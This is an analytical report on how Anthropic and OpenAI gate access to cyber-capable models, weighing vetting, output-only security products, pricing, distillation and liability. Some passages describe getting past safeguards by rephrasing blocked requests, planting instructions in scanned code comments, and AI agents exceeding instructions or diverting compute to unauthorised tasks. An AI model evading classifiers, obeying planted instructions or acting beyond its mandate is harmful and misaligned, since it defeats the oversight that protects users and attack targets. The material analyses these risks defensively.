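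This explains why both companies now set detailed rules for signing in. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, and Anthropic makes participants replace their API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys in Defense Access and will require login credentials that a fake website can't steal. For Red Team Access, it also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

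It is harder to stop people from lending their access. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users help, and administrators in its developer console all count towards them. But on its Team plan for smaller groups, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

Checking the user also does little to control an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry more risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues something its user did not intend. It advised Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents can access, and use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them.

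### Automated checks are fast but make mistakes

OpenAI wanted to automate more of its checking because staff can't examine thousands of applicants closely. Anthropic's waiting times support this argument. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which needs the most judgement.

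An automated system can also make the same mistake for many people at once. On 19 August, approved users reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. OpenAI replied, blaming a technical issue and telling those affected to verify again. Some then failed the new check, including one who had held access for more than a month. Another reported being locked out of the process after three failed attempts.

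The complaints are unconfirmed, but OpenAI acknowledged the original fault and apologised. It later said it had corrected an error in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It did not say whether the error had let in people who should have failed. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest defender who is wrongly rejected may have no effective appeal. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

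Automation therefore seems best suited to the lower tiers, where a wrongly approved user gains less capability. Both companies already work this way to some extent, with extra review for their more permissive tiers. The drawback is that defenders who need the most help have to wait the longest.

### Selling a finding instead of access to the model

On 21 August Anthropic proposed a way to reach defenders without giving each of them a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harm, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a specific output, such as a security alert or a patch.

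With direct access, an attacker can ask the model to find a flaw, then to write an exploit, and then to revise the exploit if it fails. If a classifier blocks one request, the attacker can rephrase it. A product that accepts only a program and returns only suggested repairs doesn't allow this back-and-forth.

Claude Security, Anthropic's own product of this kind, was in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers when it began running its scans on Mythos 5 that day. It now uses Mythos 5.2. Customers pay for the tokens a scan uses, with no separate fee.

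Suppose a company that makes booking software for hospitals wants to check its code. An administrator turns on Claude Security, and a developer selects the repository that holds the program's files. Mythos then searches the code. It might find that the program inserts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, which could let an outsider read patients' records.

The developer receives a finding with the type of flaw, ratings of its severity and the model's confidence, and a suggested fix. They do not receive Mythos's raw output and cannot ask the model to demonstrate an attack.

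The developer makes the repair in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code uses whichever models the company already has access to, so running a Mythos scan does not let anyone use Mythos there. If the developer asks for an exploit instead of a repair, the usual safeguards of the model in use apply. A person has to review and approve the patch before anyone can implement it.

Security companies can build similar products for their own customers. Anthropic sorts what they may offer into three types:

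| Type | Who operates the model | What the customer gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security company's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Software with a defined task | A result, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data storage on |
| Unconstrained product | Often the customer, through prompts | The model's answers | Not yet available |

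Anthropic opened this route slowly. In August it announced that it was working with partners on constrained products, but in October it was accepting applications only for managed services. It later opened applications for constrained products, and each product needs its own approval.

OpenAI had started a similar programme in June. It let participating security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Axios reported that Accenture and IBM could do the same by August. Outside the partner programme, OpenAI forbids approved users from extending their access to customers.

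These products can help defenders. OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, which scans code and proposes fixes, had helped repair more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic's customers also repaired many flaws with Claude Security before it ran on Mythos.

### Where a fixed product falls short

A report of a security flaw can help an attacker as well as the program's owner, and so can a suggested patch, because it shows where the flaw is. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository. A dishonest customer could scan the copy, keep the results secret and use them to attack anyone who runs the program.

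Anthropic initially considered the findings sensitive enough to require its Glasswing partners to keep them secret. Leaked findings can endanger people, but sharing them with the right maintainer can protect people, and critics objected that secrecy could leave smaller organisations exposed. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting partners warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reported that partners had to follow responsible disclosure practices.

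Anthropic can reply that an attacker who learns of a vulnerability must still build a working exploit, which has been the scarcer ability. This reply became stronger in September, when the public became able to use Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Since then, a dishonest customer has probably learned little more from a Claude Security scan than they could from the public model. Withholding raw output and exploits still matters, because Fable's safeguards are meant to block requests for attacks.

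The customer also controls the code being scanned, so an attacker could try to steer the model by putting instructions in the program's comments. Anthropic said that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task, but its announcement gives no test results for them. A fixed format for findings should make such attacks less useful, although an attacker might still hide information in the description of a flaw.

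More fundamentally, a fixed product can't support open-ended research. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to investigate V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. They found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers, and reported them to Google. Such work often requires a researcher to form a theory, test it and change direction, which they can't do with a product that only lets them start a scan.

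Direct access can save a lot of time in this work. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. He said the model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. His statement is a customer's endorsement in OpenAI's own announcement, but it fits the large difference in refusals between the tiers.

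Output-only access therefore works best for common jobs that developers can define in advance, such as scanning code or sorting security alerts. Specialists still need trusted access. A managed service can combine the two. For example, a small hospital can hire a vetted testing firm and receive a report without its own staff having to qualify for the model. The hospital then depends on the firm's honesty and security, as it would with any outside tester.

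### Little public evidence on misuse

Neither company's programme rules give a rate of misuse or the number of approved users who lost access for it. OpenAI named misuse as a risk when it launched Blue and Red, but its announcement described no cases. Approved users may still have misused a model. An intruder with a stolen account may send the same requests as an authorised tester, and the company may not learn that the target never agreed to the test.

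In the closest known failure, unauthorised people gained access to Mythos through a vendor. That happened under Anthropic's invitation system, so it isn't evidence of how often the wrong people pass identity checks.

Outsiders would learn much more if the companies published how many accounts they approved, how many they closed for misuse and how they discovered each case. They would also need to know how many honest applicants the checks rejected. A programme that has detected no misuse could have excellent vetting, poor monitoring or so few users that attackers have not yet tried to join.

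## How does the way a company earns money favour one approach?

A developer that restricts access to a model loses sales, while one that sells it widely has to pay for safeguards and find enough computing capacity. These costs depend on how the company earns money, so two companies with equally dangerous models could have good commercial reasons to release them differently.

### Scarce computing capacity

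In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the business writer Ben Thompson described a commercial reason to limit access to such a model. His argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* depends on the difference between marginal cost and opportunity cost. Marginal cost is what a company spends to produce one more unit. For a company that already has AI chips, the marginal cost of answering one more request is low, because the electricity costs far less than the chips did. But capacity used for one request isn't available for other work, and the opportunity cost of the request is what the company could have gained by using that capacity differently.

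Thompson's example was Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, had grown more slowly than investors expected. Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, said Microsoft had used many of its new chips for its own products and research. If it had given them all to Azure, she said, Azure would have grown by more than 40%. Microsoft preferred its own products because they had higher profit margins and kept customers paying for longer.

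Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models. Thompson argued that opening Mythos to subscribers, who don't pay per use, would have made the shortage much worse. Anthropic could earn more from the same chips by serving a limited number of organisations able and willing to pay a high price.

However, a company short of capacity has reason to charge more or cap usage, but not necessarily to vet customers. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone at a price high enough to keep demand within its capacity. This argument for restricting access also weakens as a company gets more chips. Thompson expected Anthropic to rent more chips from cloud companies at a high cost, and the rent would then largely determine the cost of serving another customer.

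### What Anthropic charged

Mythos Preview's list price is $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A request that sends 10,000 tokens of code and gets 2,000 tokens back costs $0.25 for the input and $0.25 for the output, or $0.50 in total.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 / $125 | $0.50 |
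| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | $10 / $50 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 / $50 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 | $0.16 |

Quartz (2026) called the June price a significant reduction, and The Decoder reported that it applied to both the public and the restricted model. The two versions also had the same list price in November, so Anthropic was not charging more per token for the version with fewer safeguards. A restricted model could still increase revenue in other ways, such as by attracting large customers who then buy other services.

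Customers can also pay extra for priority. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much, which raises the price of the request to $0.32. This is another way to ration capacity by price without choosing customers.

### Why heavy subscribers are expensive

Software companies traditionally charged a flat fee per user because serving one more person cost them almost nothing. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI pricing, explains that this fits AI badly because running a model costs money each time, and some customers use hundreds or thousands of times as much as others.

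The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long programming tasks until it reached the weekly limits. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, a $200 Claude plan could supply about $8,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices. At that level of use, Anthropic receives 2.5 cents for each dollar of list price ($200 ÷ $8,000). The equivalent ChatGPT plan could supply about $14,000 worth, which gives OpenAI 1.4 cents per dollar.

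Most subscribers use far less than this, so the company earns much more per token from them:

| Share of the $200 Claude plan used | List price of the tokens | Received per dollar of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8,000 | 2.5 cents |
| 10% | $800 | 25 cents |
| 2.5% | $200 | $1 |

SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic starts to lose money on its $200-a-month top plan when a subscriber uses about 10% of the allowance. That much usage would cost $800 at list price, which implies that Anthropic spends about a quarter of the list price to serve tokens. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost Anthropic about $2,000 a month.

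The opportunity cost can be even larger. If a group of servers can answer 1,000 of the example requests in an hour, customers paying Fable 5's API price bring in $200 for that hour, while subscribers using their full allowance bring in about $5. When capacity is scarce, using the servers for these subscribers instead of API customers costs the company about $195 an hour in lost revenue.

A business that charges a flat rate needs many subscribers, but it has a reason to keep its most expensive model from the subscribers who use the service most. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for usage separately, unless it found more capacity. It suspended the model before that date, but Fable 5.2 is now part of its paid plans.

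Subscriptions also bring in data. In June, Thompson suggested in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that this was a major reason for selling such generous plans, because data from real use helps improve models. A limited release supplies much less of this data, although a few expert security teams may generate more useful examples in their field than millions of casual users.

### Negotiated contracts

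A company that sells through enterprise partnerships can earn a lot from a few customers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of how developers use many companies' models through the OpenRouter service, concludes that businesses will pay high prices for models they use in critical work. A customer may also pay extra for an ability its competitors lack, but it loses that advantage when the model goes on general sale.

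A company that restricts access gives up revenue from everyone it leaves out. It also depends more on each remaining customer, who can use that dependence to bargain over price or data storage.

A developer that sells through negotiated contracts can still release its models broadly. A bank that buys AI for 50,000 employees mostly wants help with ordinary work, so its contract can cover a model that the developer also sells to the public. Only customers who need dangerous capabilities have to be on a restricted list.

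Contracts that charge for finished jobs can also make output-only access more attractive. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* gives the example of Intercom, which charges for each customer-service conversation its Fin agent resolves. A developer could similarly charge for each confirmed flaw or working patch, and earn money from a dangerous capability without letting customers direct the model.

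### Platforms need reach and trust

A platform API becomes more valuable to its owner as more developers build on it, because each developer brings their own users. A limited release keeps most developers from building on the model. They may choose a competitor's model instead, and once they have adapted their software to it, they may not switch back when the restricted model becomes available.

Platforms also have a strong reason to release early. *State of AI* finds that price has fairly little effect on demand and that many users will pay more for quality or reliability, so the company with the best model can charge a premium. But the premium can disappear quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, found that models that reason step by step before answering went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters. The study attributes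 the drop to DeepSeek's open-weight R1. A company that expects its lead to last seven months and withholds its model for two loses two of the most profitable months.

Developers also need to know how the model will behave. Anthropic originally planned to weaken Fable 5 secretly when customers used it for frontier AI development, which it estimated would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. It soon replaced that plan with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Stratechery. Even a rare hidden restriction can damage trust, because developers who get a poor result can't tell whether the restriction or their own code caused it. A platform therefore has a commercial reason to make its safeguards visible and predictable, even when secrecy would make them harder to evade.

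These incentives are weaker for a company that competes with the developers who build on its models. According to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, customers who paid by the token would get new programming models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, later than subscribers. Thompson expected Anthropic to offer more of its models' abilities through its own specialised products while restricting the API. A company that deals directly with users is harder to replace than one that supplies a model for another company's product.

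### Distillation lets competitors copy the product

Selling access widely also lets competitors buy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of improving their own models with more than 16 million Claude exchanges, generated through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

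The original developer has to pay for research and failed experiments, while a company that copies the results can skip much of that work and pay for tokens instead. If each of the 16 million exchanges had been the size of the example request, they would have cost $3.2 million at Fable 5's list price, or about $80,000 through 400 fully used subscriptions at $200 each for one month. The real exchanges were with earlier models and probably varied widely in length, so these figures only illustrate how cheap copying can be.

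A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reports that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. It also reports that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced only five weeks after Fable 5's release. The generous plans that attract ordinary subscribers therefore also subsidise competitors.

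The campaigns appear to have grown since February. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reported that Anthropic had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to ThePrint.

According to Thompson, copying hurts the original developer in two ways. A cheap open-weight model limits what the developer can charge, and the companies that run the model compete with the developer for scarce chips, which makes computing capacity more expensive.

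A limited release makes copying much harder, because nobody can hide a network of thousands of accounts among a few dozen vetted organisations. But a competitor can still copy from a rival's public model, or from the public version of the restricted one. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, gave Moonshot access to most of what Mythos 5 could do outside the blocked subjects.

The size of the commercial loss is uncertain. Counts of exchanges don't measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models, or how many customers left because of it. Many businesses benefit from cheap open models, so part of the developer's loss is a gain for others. But preventing distillation can protect the public as well as the developer's profits, because copied models may lack the original safeguards.

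### Advertisers need users

A model that only 50 organisations can use is worth almost nothing to a company that depends on advertising. Most people who use a chatbot don't pay for it, and advertising is a way to earn money from them. In February, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users but only 50 million paying consumers, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*.

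A company that earns its money from advertising might lose little by blocking dangerous subjects altogether, because few consumers want to write exploits. But identity checks would drive away casual users, so the company would have to rely almost entirely on safeguards. It also has to keep each answer cheap, which may lead it to give free users a smaller, less dangerous model.

If the company also sells to businesses, free users take up computing capacity that paying customers could use. Thompson considered ChatGPT's large audience a big opportunity cost for OpenAI until advertising brings in enough money. He argued that Meta avoids this problem because it has no enterprise or cloud business. This slightly overstates the difference, since Meta could use the same chips to train models or select advertisements, but fewer paying customers do compete for its capacity.

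### Why a company might give its weights away

Thompson also argued that Meta should publish the weights of its new Muse models, as it did with Llama. Meta's income depends on advertising, so it would give up little revenue. Publishing the weights would make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to charge high prices, and therefore to afford serving consumers for free, which would leave more of the consumer market to Meta.

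Commey lists several more private benefits of open weights. Other companies may build products that work with the model, or the model may become a technical standard. A cloud company can profit from either open or closed models, because customers need computers to run both.

A company can publish a model's weights and still sell access to the model. Moonshot opened a hosted version of Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. It recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so most customers will presumably pay Moonshot or a cloud company to run it for them.

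A limited release would prevent most of these benefits, because outsiders couldn't build freely on the model. But a company that publishes the weights loses control over price as well as safety. Any cloud company with the weights may be able to offer the same model for less, depending on the licence.

### When broad distribution pays

To compare broad distribution with a limited release, a company has to weigh the extra revenue against the extra costs over the same period. Broad distribution pays when:

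added revenue > displaced revenue + safeguard costs + custom lost to false blocks + losses to distillation + the company's own share of expected harm

The table defines each term and gives an invented amount for one year. The last column shows how far each amount could change, if the others stayed the same, before a limited release became more profitable.

| Term | What it includes | Amount | Limited release is better if it |
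|---|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | What new customers would pay if there were no false blocks | $500 million | falls below $420 million |
| Displaced revenue | What the company could have earned from the same computing capacity | $200 million | rises above $280 million |
| Safeguard costs | Building, testing and running classifiers, and reviewing flagged use | $40 million | rises above $120 million |
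| Custom lost to false blocks | Revenue from honest customers who leave or buy less | $30 million | rises above $110 million |
| Losses to distillation | Revenue lost to models trained on the answers | $100 million | rises above $180 million |
| Own share of expected harm | Compensation, fines and business lost after misuse | $50 million | rises above $130 million |

The costs add up to $420 million, so broad distribution leaves the company $80 million better off. If a large business customer then offers an extra $100 million for the capacity the public version would use, displaced revenue rises to $300 million and total costs to $520 million, so the limited release becomes $20 million more profitable. If the company later gets enough chips to serve everyone, displaced revenue falls to zero, but the company has to add the cost of the new chips.

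A competitor's release can change both the added revenue from broad distribution and its costs. Suppose a rival starts selling a similar model to the public, and the added revenue falls from $500 million to $400 million. On its own, this would make the limited release better. But distillers could now copy the rival's model instead, so the company's losses to distillation might fall from $100 million to $10 million. Its total costs would then be $330 million, less than the added revenue, so broad distribution would again be more profitable.

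The revenue model affects which terms are largest. Displaced revenue matters most to a company with more business orders than its chips can serve. False blocks are especially costly for a platform, because developers can send their requests to another model. Distillation hardly matters to a company that gives away its weights, and most of the added revenue has to come from its other products.

A company can compare the two approaches separately for each capability instead of choosing one for the whole model. It may find that it should sell programming help to everyone but exploit development only to vetted customers.

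### How long to delay a release

A company can also begin with a limited release and widen it later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how long the first stage should last. In the paper's game, a company gives defenders a new model and decides how many weeks to wait before attackers can use it too. Defenders benefit from a head start because fixing a flaw and getting the patch installed takes more steps than exploiting the flaw.

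The company's payoff in the model is:

payoff = defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

The best delay is shorter when each week of waiting causes a larger loss, and longer when the new model is a bigger improvement. Landolt and colleagues calculated a best delay of 24 weeks for Mythos Preview, using two software flaws and assuming that each week of delay causes a loss equal to 5% of the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.

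The 24 weeks are not a good estimate of how long Anthropic should have waited. The researchers had to choose how heavily to penalize delay themselves, and five simulated experts running on GPT-5.1 estimated how quickly the models could find, exploit and repair flaws. A public release in the game also gives attackers the full model, whereas Anthropic put safeguards on Fable 5.

The game is more useful for showing what happens when a company counts only part of the benefit to others. Landolt and colleagues assume that the company values defenders' welfare in full. The 24-week delay is then worthwhile, because compared with immediate release it gives defenders 3.48 units and costs the company 1.2 (24 × 0.05). If the company counted only a tenth of the defenders' gain, or about 0.35, it would choose a much shorter delay or none.

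### Most of the harm falls on outsiders

The same problem affects the last term in the comparison, which includes only the harm that the company pays for. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests estimating total harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, their chance of success, the damage each one does, and an exposure factor for the type of release. The factor is 1 for a public API and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

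Suppose a public release would lead to 5,000 additional attempted attacks a year, of which 2.5% succeed and do $10 million of damage each. The expected harm is $1.25 billion. If a limited release has an exposure factor of 0.2, its expected harm is $250 million, so broad distribution adds $1 billion. The company in the table counted only $50 million of that, or 5%. The other $950 million falls mainly on the victims of the attacks.

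In Commey's model, a private developer aims to maximize profit minus its share of the harm. He does not estimate that share, and his formal results concern what is best for society. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that when a new model makes cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and AI companies don't fully consider them when deciding on release and access.

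Neither selling to enterprises nor selling advertising guarantees that a company will choose safely. A company with plenty of chips might sell a dangerous model to everyone because most of the harm would fall on other people, while a company short of chips might limit access to the same model only until it had enough chips to serve more customers.

Investors may not correct this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. The more they divert, the more likely a loss affecting many firms becomes. Investors demand compensation for their own risk, but each treats the probability of the loss as fixed, even though their combined decisions affect it. The model covers misbehaving AI agents, not human attackers, but lenders could make a similar mistake if they consider only whether a developer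 can repay them and ignore the damage to others.

### What liability could change

Courts can make a company bear more of the harm it causes by ordering it to compensate victims, but only up to what the company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to compensate everyone it might injure. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can expect to pay at most $100 million a year, even if courts always find it liable.

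Compulsory insurance can reduce this gap, because the company pays for the risk every year through its premiums. It has to be compulsory, since a company has no reason to insure itself against claims it could never pay. There is strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem in environmental law, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Insurers may find it harder to set accurate premiums for frontier AI, because they have few past disasters to learn from.

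*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI developers based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody proved them at fault, and they would have to carry insurance. The law would cap their liability to keep the risk insurable, but the cap would be well above what they could probably pay themselves.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who join a system of private oversight receive protection from many lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. The oversight might reduce the harm from misuse, but with this protection developers would be liable for less of whatever harm remained.

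These rules could change the decision in the example. If legal protection cut the company's share of the added harm from 5% to zero, broad distribution would be $130 million more profitable than a limited release, up from $80 million. If compulsory insurance raised the share to 15%, broad distribution would be $20 million less profitable than a limited release.

Making the company pay for more of the harm could also lead it to restrict a model too much, because it doesn't receive all the benefits of wider access. Suppose broad distribution would cause $1 billion of harm but let defenders prevent $1.2 billion of other attacks. A company that had to pay for all the harm would choose a limited release unless the people it protected paid it enough to cover its loss. Commey points out that restricted access also protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer, whether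 or not it improves security.

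## Do the companies' decisions fit their commercial incentives?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances, and what they did later in 2026, appear to weaken a simple commercial explanation of their choices that April. Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. OpenAI, which then earned more from ChatGPT's consumers than from businesses, argued for wide access. Each choice seemed to fit the company's business model at the time.

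### Where the money comes from

Anthropic published detailed accounts on 26 October, when it filed an S-1 prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the company had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, none of it from advertising. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, the only quarterly profit among the results it disclosed.

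*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that customers who pay by use supplied 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, so subscriptions supplied at most a fifth. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) added that the five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, and that nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing capacity and compete with it.

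Anthropic has some very large customers, but many have made no long-term commitment and can leave easily. Its own contracts for computing capacity run for years and require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. This business resembles a platform more than a set of negotiated partnerships, and a platform has a strong incentive to sell its best model early. Anthropic went against that incentive when it withheld Mythos Preview from most of its customers.

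Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told shareholders in August that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Consumers had supplied 60% at the start of the year, and Friar had expected businesses to catch up only by the end of it. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion. Advertising, which the company had begun testing in ChatGPT in February, was approaching $1 billion a year, or about 2.5% of the total.

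Anthropic and OpenAI count some cloud sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who said OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%. If about half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud providers, the providers keep roughly 12 to 20 cents of each dollar of those sales.

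That is too little to explain the gap between the two companies' annual revenue rates, which were about $65 billion and $40 billion at the time. But it does affect the comparison of their customers. Most customers who buy AI through a cloud provider are businesses, so OpenAI's method probably makes its business share look smaller than Anthropic's method would. OpenAI's business revenue may therefore have overtaken its consumer revenue earlier than Friar's figures suggest.

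### Four explanations for withholding Mythos

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because the model was dangerous. Critics and analysts have suggested three other reasons: a shortage of computing capacity, protection from distillation, and publicity before the share sale. All four could have played a part, but Anthropic would be expected to behave differently depending on which was the main reason.

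| Main reason | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Danger | Anthropic restricts the dangerous abilities and sells the rest once it can separate them |
| Shortage of capacity | Access widens when Anthropic gets more chips, and price decides who gets in |
| Protection from distillation | Anthropic keeps its best general abilities from the public, even for harmless work |
| Publicity before the share sale | Announcements cluster around steps in the sale, and outside testers find the claims exaggerated |

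### Danger explains what Anthropic still restricts

Since June, Anthropic has sold two versions of one model, Fable and Mythos, at the same list price, but only vetted customers can buy Mythos. The restriction mainly denies other customers help with the subjects that Anthropic considers dangerous, as the first explanation predicts. A shortage of chips does not explain the restriction, because both versions need roughly the same computing capacity for the same work. Fear of copying does not explain it either, because a competitor can copy most of the model's general ability from Fable.

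The nine weeks before Fable's release are harder to interpret. Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, including its ordinary programming ability, and all four explanations predict that decision.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an October post on X by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. He attributed the whole delay to safety and wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

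The dates in June do not fit this account perfectly. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, it said that adequate safeguards did not yet exist, but it released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic could not have designed, built and tested such safeguards in a week, so it must have been close to finishing them when it made that statement. It may have been waiting for final test results. But the UK AI Security Institute was still improving its jailbreak when Fable went on sale, and Anthropic had accepted very broad biology safeguards to avoid a longer delay.

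The danger seems to have determined which abilities Anthropic restricted, while commercial pressure probably influenced the release date. A company can sincerely believe a model is too dangerous to sell without safeguards and still want to sell it as soon as the safeguards are barely good enough.

### Capacity affected the terms of sale

Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It acknowledged in its prospectus that it had sometimes wanted more than cloud providers would supply, as Franzen reported. It also planned to remove Fable 5 from flat-rate subscriptions after two weeks unless it found more capacity. The timing of its new capacity roughly fits this explanation. In May, Anthropic was committed to paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. By October it expected those payments to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried.

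Mythos 5 launched in June at 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, although demand was growing so fast that second-quarter revenue was 2.4 times that of the first quarter. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was using price to ration scarce chips, since a company doing so would not normally cut its price so steeply. However, Mythos 5 was a newer model and may have been much cheaper to run, in which case Anthropic could have lowered the price and still earned as much from each chip.

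Anthropic's choice of partners is more informative. A shortage gives a company reason to favour the customers who will pay the most, and some Glasswing partners, such as Apple and JPMorganChase, could afford high prices. But Anthropic also admitted organisations that maintain free software, required new partners to meet security standards, and offered up to $100 million in credits. It could have dealt with the shortage more simply by charging everyone a high price.

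Capacity also affects how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. Azhar (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. On that evidence, Anthropic could lose a third of a model's best earning period by withholding it for two months. But if all of Anthropic's chips were in use, customers using Mythos would have displaced customers using older Claude models, and waiting would have lost Anthropic only the difference between what the two groups paid.

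This loss seems to have been bearable. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though it sold no Mythos-class model to the public for the first ten of the quarter's thirteen weeks and suspended Fable soon after releasing it. Thompson's explanation is in tension with Amodei's claim of sacrifice, because the shorter Anthropic was of chips, the less revenue it gave up by withholding the model. Anthropic could still have lost some of its lead over competitors, which is the loss Amodei emphasised.

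### Distillation is a weak explanation

If Anthropic had withheld the model mainly to prevent copying, it would not have released Fable 5, which gave the public nearly all of the model's general ability. Moonshot used Fable's answers to train Kimi K3 within weeks. Anthropic had added a classifier against distillation to make copying harder, but it released Fable despite the risk.

Anthropic also earns money from some of the people it is trying to stop. In its prospectus, it estimated that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Fried reported that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and the same share of that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Blocking these customers would immediately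 reduce Anthropic's revenue, while the benefit of having fewer copies of its models would come later and be hard to measure.

Fear of copying may still have contributed to the delay between April and June. By then Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, and delaying the public version gave them less time to copy the new model. But while Anthropic made cybersecurity safeguards a condition of release, there is no sign that it did the same for preventing copying.

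### Was it publicity for the share sale?

Anthropic confidentially filed its first IPO documents on 1 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). It announced the Glasswing expansion the next day and released Fable a week later. An investor following this news would have learned that about 200 important organisations were using Anthropic's strongest model and that everyone else could soon buy a version of it.

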